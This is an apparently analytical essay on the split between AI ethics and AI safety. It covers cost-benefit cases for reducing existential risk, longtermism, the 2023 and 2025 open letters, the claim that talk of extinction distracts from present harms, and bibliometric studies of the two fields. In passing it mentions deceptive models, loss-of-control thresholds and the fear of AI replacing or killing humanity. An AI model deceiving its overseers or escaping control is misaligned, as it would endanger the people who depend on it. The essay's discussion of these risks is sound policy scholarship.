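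AI research gets at most $10 billion of the package and has no such record. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, that spending breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.0016 percentage points. If Ord's 10 percent estimate is right, the research would need to remove about one part in 700 of the decade's risk from AI. If the risk is instead the 0.12 percent that FRI's median sceptic gave, spread evenly over the decades until 2100, the research would need to remove about a tenth.

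The comparison is slightly unfair to the research, because FRI's definition excluded disasters that kill five billion people but allow a fairly quick recovery. Even so, someone could accept the moral premises and still doubt that $10 billion would reduce an unprecedented danger by a tenth. That doubt is partly pragmatic, and Shulman and Thornley answer it only with their own judgement.

### Who benefits and who pays

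Another objection is that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone is equally likely to die in a catastrophe, and they price only American lives, though they mention foreign lives as a further reason to act.

Including lives outside the United States makes the $400 billion package look much more cost-effective, but still less so than bednets. Counting only American lives, the package costs about $2.2 million per life saved. Worldwide, reducing the risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. With the more optimistic reduction of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still four times the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets.

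Spending $400 billion on bednets could not save lives at that rate, because malaria kills only about 600,000 people a year. But someone who gives priority to the worst off and counts everyone in the world would pay for the nets first. Shulman and Thornley compare their package with American transport and environmental rules, and it does well by that comparison.

The sum also leaves out harms that do not kill, such as losing a job to a biased hiring system, but cost-benefit analysis can include them. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. They cite a regulation on access for disabled people, for which the US Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. A government could count public concern about discriminatory software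 in the same way. A critic concerned with justice may object that this makes the protection of a minority depend on how much the majority cares.

### What a longtermist would add

Strong longtermism supports much larger sacrifices. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a strong longtermist would value preventing extinction about 12,500 times as much as someone who counts only the eight billion people alive now. A government that acted on this could build self-sufficient colonies, perhaps underground, whose residents would train to restart civilisation. It could pay scientists large salaries to avoid dangerous research, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to find the money. It would probably also move funds from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics, since Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term prospects this century at only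 0.1 percent.

Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject such a programme. They also think it would add little safety, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure adopted makes the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories cut the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

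The example is sound, but by Shulman and Thornley's own estimates, the package would leave most of the risk in place, lowering it from 1.85 percent per decade by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. If some expensive measure could remove much of the rest, a longtermist government would reduce the risk considerably more than one that follows cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate what the more expensive measures would achieve.

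The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the longtermist side of the comparison. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that reducing existential risk is worth much less than longtermists think, even if the risk is high. In a simple version of his argument, each century that humanity survives has the value *v*, and every century brings the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

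*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk, *r*, by a share *f* and change nothing later. They gain a probability *fr* of reaching a future worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century. The gain is therefore *fv*, which does not depend on the risk. A higher risk leaves more to prevent now, but it makes the future that prevention saves proportionally shorter. Even if people removed all of this century's risk, they would gain no more than the value of one century.

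Longtermists can reply that the danger will fall steeply once humanity has survived the arrival of its most powerful technologies, perhaps because well-designed AI will help manage the others. Thorstad doubts that they have good reason to expect this. The risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century for humanity to have an expected future of a million years. If it instead stayed at 17 percent, with ten billion people living in each century, the $100 that Greaves and MacAskill value at 100 lives would be worth about 0.06 lives, only about twice as much as the bednets.

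If Thorstad is right, longtermists have less reason to demand more than cost-benefit analysis justifies. But none of this weakens Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which leaves out the distant future. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is a greater challenge to the calculation, because it disputes the arguments that AI will rapidly improve itself, and anyone it persuades will think an AI disaster less likely.

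### Living people may want AI sooner

Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers the harm that AI might do but not the good. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes both, and counts only people who already exist. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence works as hoped, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

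(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, some delay is usually worthwhile, but the best delay is typically months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. Giving priority to the worst off usually shortens the best delay further, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky deployment, and many of them will not live to see a safer one.

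In 2003 Bostrom argued that standard utilitarians, who count all future lives, should maximise the safety of technological development, not its speed. The two papers address different questions, but they show how much can depend on whose lives count. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not on their own imply any particular policy. He also acknowledges that people care about their grandchildren and may care about future generations. His models leave out concern for future generations, which a government that counted altruistic willingness to pay would include.

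Both sides of this conflict can still agree on safety research, because people who want superintelligence soon also want to survive its launch. The conflict does make it harder to agree on slowing development. Shulman and Thornley themselves list missed cures among the burdens that very cautious regulation would impose on living people.

### Three manifestos

Differences in values seldom explained podcast guests' disputes about existential risk, but people describe their ideals more fully in manifestos. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three in *The Stories We Govern By*. They chose one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, to represent people worried about existential risk, one by Andreessen to represent those who want to accelerate AI, and one by DAIR to represent critical scholars.

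The writers want quite different futures. MIRI puts human survival first. Andreessen wants growth and abundance, and believes technology can solve every material problem. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology, to be paid for their part in research, and to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them.

They disagree just as much about what is wrong today. MIRI blames laboratories and researchers for not taking the danger seriously, Andreessen blames regulators and pessimists, and DAIR blames a research system that serves markets and powerful institutions. Oldenburg and Papyshev therefore argue that the policy disagreements reflect conflicting ideas about who should hold power. MIRI would give it to governments acting together, Andreessen to entrepreneurs, and DAIR to communities.

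Three texts can illustrate a moral divide but cannot show how common it is. People write manifestos to set themselves apart, and a typical safety researcher may agree with much of DAIR's manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev present their study as a snapshot and do not claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers. Their argument that all three texts treat the future as predetermined seems overstated, since MIRI and DAIR both call for a change of course and predict disaster only if people fail to make it.

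As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments record the harms AI causes, compensate victims, test rules on a small scale and revise them. Many people in both camps could support recording harms and compensating victims. But learning from incidents requires a second chance, and LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether there would be one. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open whether AI will resemble nuclear power, whose regulators learned from accidents.

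### Which policies survive the moral disagreement

Pandemic prevention is the easiest policy to justify under different moral views. Longtermists rank it highly, and its benefits to people alive today don't depend on a contested forecast. Someone concerned with the worst off might want other health programmes first, or want rich countries to pay, but would have little reason to oppose it.

AI safety research also has broad support, assuming it has some chance of working. Gebru and Torres would probably support it least, because they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible. Grants to companies trying to build AGI would conflict with that advice. They could more easily accept funding for independent testers, who could look for discriminatory errors as well as dangerous abilities.

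Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save only a small fraction of the people alive now, so they appeal mainly to longtermists. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend only as much on them as citizens are willing to pay. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough for extensive refuges.

Whether a long halt to advanced AI is justified depends on one's moral view. For a strong longtermist, even a small reduction in existential risk could justify it. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who counts only people alive today should usually reject it, unless the danger is extreme and safety research is making very little progress.

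People with very different values support a halt to building AGI or superintelligence. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence because it expects such a system to kill everyone. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI because of how the attempt affects marginalised people and the distribution of power. They might all welcome a rule against building such systems, each for their own reasons, which would make it an incompletely theorized agreement. They would probably disagree about how to enforce it, since a world authority strong enough to stop every laboratory would concentrate power in the way that Gebru and Torres oppose.

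## The open letters and the claim that talk of extinction distracts

People in both camps have had chances to support a halt for their own reasons. The Future of Life Institute asked for one in open letters in March 2023 and October 2025. In May 2023, another AI safety organisation published a one-sentence warning about extinction. Several well-known AI ethics researchers rejected the March 2023 letter and argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. This argument is partly empirical, and researchers have begun to test it.

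### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Bengio and Elon Musk, and the total has since reached 31,810. The laboratories were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not apply to systems already on the market.

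The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They welcomed the proposal for watermarks and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. But they thought the warnings about "powerful digital minds" were hype that leads people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They complained that the letter ignored exploited workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected,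 such as gig workers, artists, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

The two sets of demands overlap a good deal. The reply is a little harsh to claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the signatories asked for liability and worried about propaganda and lost jobs. But they didn't mention the workers, and the pause they proposed would have left every existing system running.

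On Sunstein's model, the four authors could have supported the shared demands and ignored the reasons. An open letter makes this difficult because it publishes both, and they objected most to the reasons. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and in July 2023 Musk announced his own AI company.

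### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, avoided some of these problems by leaving most of the detail out of its *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy and no explanation of how extinction might happen. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

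Some signatories work on AI ethics. They include Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later wrote with Gyevnár about how each camp caricatures the other. Kasirzadeh has since argued that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually, as smaller harms accumulate. Someone who believes this can sign a warning about extinction without neglecting present problems.

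The organisers tried to forestall the charge of distraction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says it is crucial to address the harm that people around the world already feel. But the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. A week or so later, at a conference on human rights and technology, Gebru called such warnings a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation and the loss of privacy. Her organisation and the Future of Life Institute were campaigning for the same treaty on autonomous weapons, but cooperating on that policy had not led them to agree on priorities.

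Some prominent signatories did rank present harms below extinction. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes two interviews from 2023. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he considered the replacement of humans by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone could make either remark and still want to solve all these problems, but a listener worried that present harms would lose attention could reasonably hear both as a warning.

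### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Almost 65,000 people signed in the first days, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The total has since passed 134,000.

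This text comes closer to an incompletely theorized agreement. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, a date later than the launch), mentions lost jobs, civil liberties and dignity before extinction. Signatories gave very different reasons for signing. Russell mentioned extinction, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights and inequality, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about products that "groom our kids" and exist to show them advertisements. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed the same text as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

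Paolo Benanti, an ethicist who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. Hardin names none of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors among the signatories, although Gebru also wants researchers to stop trying to build AGI. This is possibly because a ban on superintelligence assumes that somebody might build it, and the four authors had dismissed "digital minds" as imaginary. Their proposals concern what companies do now.

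The statement is also vague. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the policy analyst Dean Ball thought any practical version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark answers in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that experts and legislators can work out the wording once there is the political will for a ban. Stix and Maas, by contrast, warned against agreeing only on principles. Some people who signed to defend civil liberties might withdraw once they saw how governments meant to enforce the ban.

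### What the distraction argument claims

Roytburg and Miller summarise the argument as a complaint about "deferred justice", meaning that fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future dangers. The argument combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Attention is limited.** To support this, one would have to find a budget, a legislative calendar or a newspaper page on which more room for one subject means less for the other.
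- **Talk of extinction takes attention from present harms.** This requires a fall in concern, money or legislation for present harms that follows such talk and that nothing else explains well.
- **The shift benefits AI companies.** One would want to see companies promoting the subject and getting weaker rules or more investment as a result.
- **People whom AI already harms pay the price.** This requires showing that they have less protection than they would have had otherwise.

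Either claim can be true without the other. A company might profit from its reputation for taking extinction seriously even if public concern about bias stayed the same, and a shift of attention might hurt people even if no company intended it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess a version of the argument assembled from newspapers, blogs and a *Nature* editorial. In this version, talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Their objection about cause and effect is sound,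 although Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the question.

However, Swoboda and colleagues leave the limits on attention out of their premises. They have the critic assume that distraction follows if the four effects occur. This makes the argument easier to attack, because more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. A critic has a stronger case if they start from the fact that a legislative session has a fixed number of hours.

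The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a research centre on existential risk, accepts that time and money are finite. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argues that this is a reason to study both kinds of risk together, since separate specialists are likely to use the money less efficiently. He may be right where one measure, such as an independent audit, might reduce both risks. But his argument doesn't help a foundation with one grant left to choose between a study of biased hiring and a study of deceptive models.

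### How headlines about extinction affect readers

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology and registered their hypotheses in advance.

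One group saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in similar prose. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. (Only the June experiment included all three ratings.)

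The headlines about extinction did make people take that danger more seriously. Ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses.

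| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (scale of 1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
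| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only significant change was in February, when people who had read about extinction became slightly more willing to believe that AI could also cause immediate harm. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

The fall of 0.42 points in May is the best evidence for distraction, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely. But participants in June rated every statement about immediate harms, while those in May each rated one chosen at random, so June was not an exact repetition. The paper's title is somewhat more definite than these results.

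The experiments also measured a mild form of distraction. Participants could rate both dangers highly, and they never had to choose which article to read, which charity to support or which bill to debate first. They read a few headlines once, and the reported results include no later follow-up. Several years of news about extinction might affect people differently.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes puts the conclusion more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, using the study to declare that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The essay's general idea, that worrying about one danger of AI often makes people worry about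 others, fits the February result. But many critics are making a claim about institutions, which the study didn't examine.

### Papers, money and legislators' time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, also concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. Some newer evidence on these exists, but it consists of counts and individual cases.

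The largest count comes from Silva and Oduro, who used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5 percent of the papers to 6.4 percent and overtook AI ethics. A smaller share for ethics would not necessarily mean less research on it, because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, grew from 138 papers to 444, slightly faster than the whole collection. Only 1.3 percent of the safety papers were about catastrophic risk, so little of the growth in safety research concerned extinction.

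The study offers more support for the claim about who is neglected. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none named Black communities, and only 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because each paper went into a single category and AI ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racist chatbots would therefore normally have counted as ethics. Even so, eight is very few for a field that aims to protect everyone.

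Silva and Oduro also looked at the frameworks in which AI companies state what would make a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Most have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. These documents matter more than headlines because they determine when a company has promised to act. But the companies that chose to leave out discrimination could add a threshold for it without removing the one for biological weapons, so the omission doesn't show that one danger displaced the other.

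AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, makes the fullest case about money and politics. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) point out in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also describe a fellowship through which the foundation placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including the "Insight Forums" with outside experts that began in 2023.

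This is good evidence that people worried about extreme risks have money and access, but weaker evidence that anyone else lost them. Open Philanthropy also funds causes other than AI, so it might otherwise have spent the $336 million on malaria or pandemics. One of the nine Senate forums dealt mainly with alignment and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In 2025, California's governor signed a law on how AI companies guard against severe risks and a law requiring chatbots to have safeguards against suicide, within about a month of each other. A stronger test would be to track one foundation or legislature over several years and see whether its work on present harms shrank when interest in extinction grew.

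### Do the warnings help AI companies?

Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies because profits are safe if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can also earn a reputation for responsibility by paying for safety research, while putting off questions about how it treats workers or users. *Nature*'s editors suggested in June 2023 that fear of an all-powerful machine also attracts investors and weakens the case for regulation.

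OpenAI's behaviour fits part of this argument. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for the most powerful AI models, and two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. This doesn't show that the warning about extinction made the lobbying more effective.

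The 2025 statement is a useful comparison because it asked for a ban on superintelligence, which would threaten the plans of every company trying to build it. Tegmark says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he personally invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. Three heads of leading companies had signed the 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing. Tegmark is an interested party, but the difference suggests that companies tolerate talk of extinction as long as it doesn't require them to act. The 2025 statement also counts against the claim by Loi and colleagues that people who focus on long-term risks avoid threatening business models.

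### Evaluating a risk and the politics of risk

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend distinguishing the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. This distinction helps explain why the two sides often seem to be answering different questions. Evaluation covers questions such as how likely AI is to kill everyone and how many patients a biased medical algorithm harms. The politics of risk concerns who gets to name the dangers, whose warnings governments hear and who profits from the response.

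Price is mostly concerned with evaluation. Like Rudner, he wants the standard of evidence to depend on the stakes. He suggests a very rough upper limit on the risk from a technology that could destroy humanity: about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight. The lowest forecast in FRI's debate, one in a million, was ten times that limit. Price also thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless those motives affect how credible the warning is.

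That is good advice for estimating a probability, but it doesn't address most of the complaint from Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors. A chief executive could be right that AI is dangerous and still be the wrong person to write the rules. When Gebru and her colleagues ask for gig workers and artists to have a say, they are making a claim about power, which a better forecast of extinction would not resolve. They agree with the signatories of the pause letter that technology executives should not be left to decide, but they didn't trust the institute, with its wealthy donor, to represent everybody else.

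Loi and colleagues think the conflict is deeper. They argue that as long as longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people, present harms will always seem less important and real dialogue will be impossible. This is a fair objection to strong longtermism, but it doesn't apply to everyone who warns about extinction. Shulman and Thornley's calculation works without counting future generations, and Tegmark fears for people alive now. Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe, by eroding democracies until they can no longer coordinate against serious threats. A longtermist could evaluate that possibility with the same methods as any other risk.

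More evidence, such as a foundation's grant records, could settle some of the quarrel. If the records showed that grants for AI safety had replaced grants for AI ethics, defenders of the open letters would have to accept that distraction had occurred at that foundation. If they did not, critics would have to give up that part of the argument, but could still object to who wrote the letters and who paid for them. Sætra and Danaher warn that without a proper discussion, people may end up managing neither kind of risk. In 2023 no major AI laboratory announced the pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested, and the US Congress did not pass the disclosure rules that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors wanted.

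## How often AI ethics and AI safety papers engage each other

The quarrels over the open letters took place mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews. In their research papers, the two communities seldom argue because they seldom mention each other. In a study published in March 2026 and revised in October, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4 percent of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the other field.

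### Two scales and four modes

The collection contains 1,775 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety, published up to 2025. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement and for integration. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that mentions the other field only in passing scores 2, and one that is mainly about the other field's positions scores 4. Integration is how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together. A study of bias with one paragraph on safety risks scores 2, and a method or policy designed to serve both fields scores 4.

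A polemic can engage intensely with its opponents and integrate nothing, so the two scores give four combinations, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 3,390 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

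Coexistence is the least obvious of these. For example, a proposal for auditing AI systems might cover both discrimination and dangerous abilities without discussing why the two fields disagree.

Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Such papers make up about 1.5 percent of the ethics collection and 0.3 percent of the safety collection. Safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers, a type that makes up 2.1 percent of the safety collection and 1.2 percent of the ethics collection. Papers that engage closely with the other field are more likely to discuss how to anticipate or describe catastrophic risk. About 44 percent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers do so, compared with 21 percent of the coexisting ones. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three manifestos is part of the debate about catastrophic risk.

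### How reliable the count is

Under the scoring rules, working on the other field's topics does not count as engagement. An ethics paper about training models with human feedback, a standard safety technique, scores 1 unless it also discusses what safety researchers think. Disengaged papers can therefore still overlap considerably with the other field's topics. One of the two researchers also labelled every paper with the risks and remedies it covered. Of the labels on disengaged ethics papers, 17 percent were from the safety list, and of those on disengaged safety papers, 28 percent were from the ethics list.

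The two collections also contain different kinds of papers. Judging by the randomly chosen examples that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, the ethics papers come mostly from the AIES and FAccT conferences. The safety collection includes work from 35 laboratories and research groups, among them Google Research, Meta and OpenAI, and much of it is ordinary engineering. One safety paper, about making robots learn more robustly, dates from 2011, so it could hardly have engaged with a community whose main conferences began in 2018. The mix of papers may also explain part of the difference in how confrontational the two collections are, since AIES and FAccT publish essays that criticise how people talk about AI, and a paper on robot learning has little room for that.

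Human readers checked the scores of 272 papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the readers saw the model's reasons. Those reasons may have helped them notice passages they had missed, but may also have swayed their judgment, so the initial figures better indicate whether independent readers would agree.

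These categories are so rare that small errors matter. If the model misclassified only 1 percent of the disengaged papers, about 34 papers would be in the wrong category, more than the whole confrontational group. Such errors affect the main result much less. Even if three times as many papers as the model found engage with or integrate the other field, 86 percent still do not.

The study doesn't include a similar count for any other pair of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95.4 percent is unusual. Most papers on heart disease probably don't discuss the priorities of cancer researchers either, and that isn't considered a divide. The collection also leaves out social media and the forums where safety researchers publish much of their thinking, such as LessWrong, so it probably understates how often people in the two camps attack each other.

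### A problem both fields have found

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify seven kinds of risk that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers study, including AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both groups also study human values. Ethics researchers ask people what they prefer and where their values conflict, and safety researchers train models on people's judgements.

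The most common shared concern is what a test of an AI system proves. About three quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group discuss it, in almost equal proportions for the two fields. Eriksson and colleagues, on the ethics side, complain that many benchmarks never clearly define what they are supposed to measure. On the safety side, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, which are small programs that read a language model's internal activity and are meant to detect whether the model represents a sentence as true. They found that a probe might be detecting something else, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. If most of the false sentences used to build a probe contain the word "not", a probe that merely detects "not" will seem to detect falsehood, but it will wrongly classify a true sentence such as "Paris is not in Spain" as false.

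A test of hiring software can go wrong in the same way. The software might pass a bias test by giving identical CVs the same score whatever the name, while recruiters follow its advice when it favours men and overrule it when it favours women. In both cases the score is accurate but does not support the conclusion people want to draw. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together is a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot establish. The fields would not need to agree about the probability of extinction to produce one.

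Even when the two fields share a problem, their solutions can conflict. Weidinger and colleagues noted that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than making it only one of these. Someone has to decide which protection to weaken and who will bear the harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic research on such conflicts. Papers that engage with or integrate the other field tend to be about values and governance, and they rarely deal with the engineering, where many of these conflicts arise.

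### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller identified every pair of people who had written a paper together in their collection of 6,442 conference papers. In 83.1 percent of these pairs, both people were on the same side of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety.

This figure overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but about half the authors in the network matched keywords from both lists. They also labelled authors by the papers they had written, so writing a paper together made two authors more likely to get the same label. Co-authors would often match even if they had chosen each other without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this can't correct for the problem because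 shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers.

They also measured how much the fields depend on a few well-connected people. A chain of co-authors can link two researchers who have never worked together, as when A has written with B and B with C. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appear on 58.0 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 52.9 percent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people in AI research having very many co-authors, and only a little of it is specific to the divide.

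Chains of up to five links join 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled. This is better evidence of a gap. But the chains join 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers and only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be linked to a given safety researcher than to a given ethics researcher. The safety community seems fairly well connected and the ethics community scattered, which is not quite the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

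### Why the fields neglect each other

None of the three kinds of disagreement directly explains why the two fields engage each other so rarely. A researcher who thinks that warnings of extinction are false, or that they distract from present harms, has a reason to write against them, but only 32 papers do anything like that. Disagreement could still contribute indirectly, because people may choose a field based on what they believe about the risks and then have no professional reason to read the other one. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the fields are separate because of the distraction argument and because engineers complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. They can't test either suggestion with their data on co-authors.

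Researchers themselves give more weight to practical obstacles. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They asked mainly about research with human participants, such as interviews and experiments with users, but also about collaboration across disciplines. Research with human participants is more established in AI ethics than in AI safety, so the obstacles that keep safety researchers from doing it also make joint projects harder.

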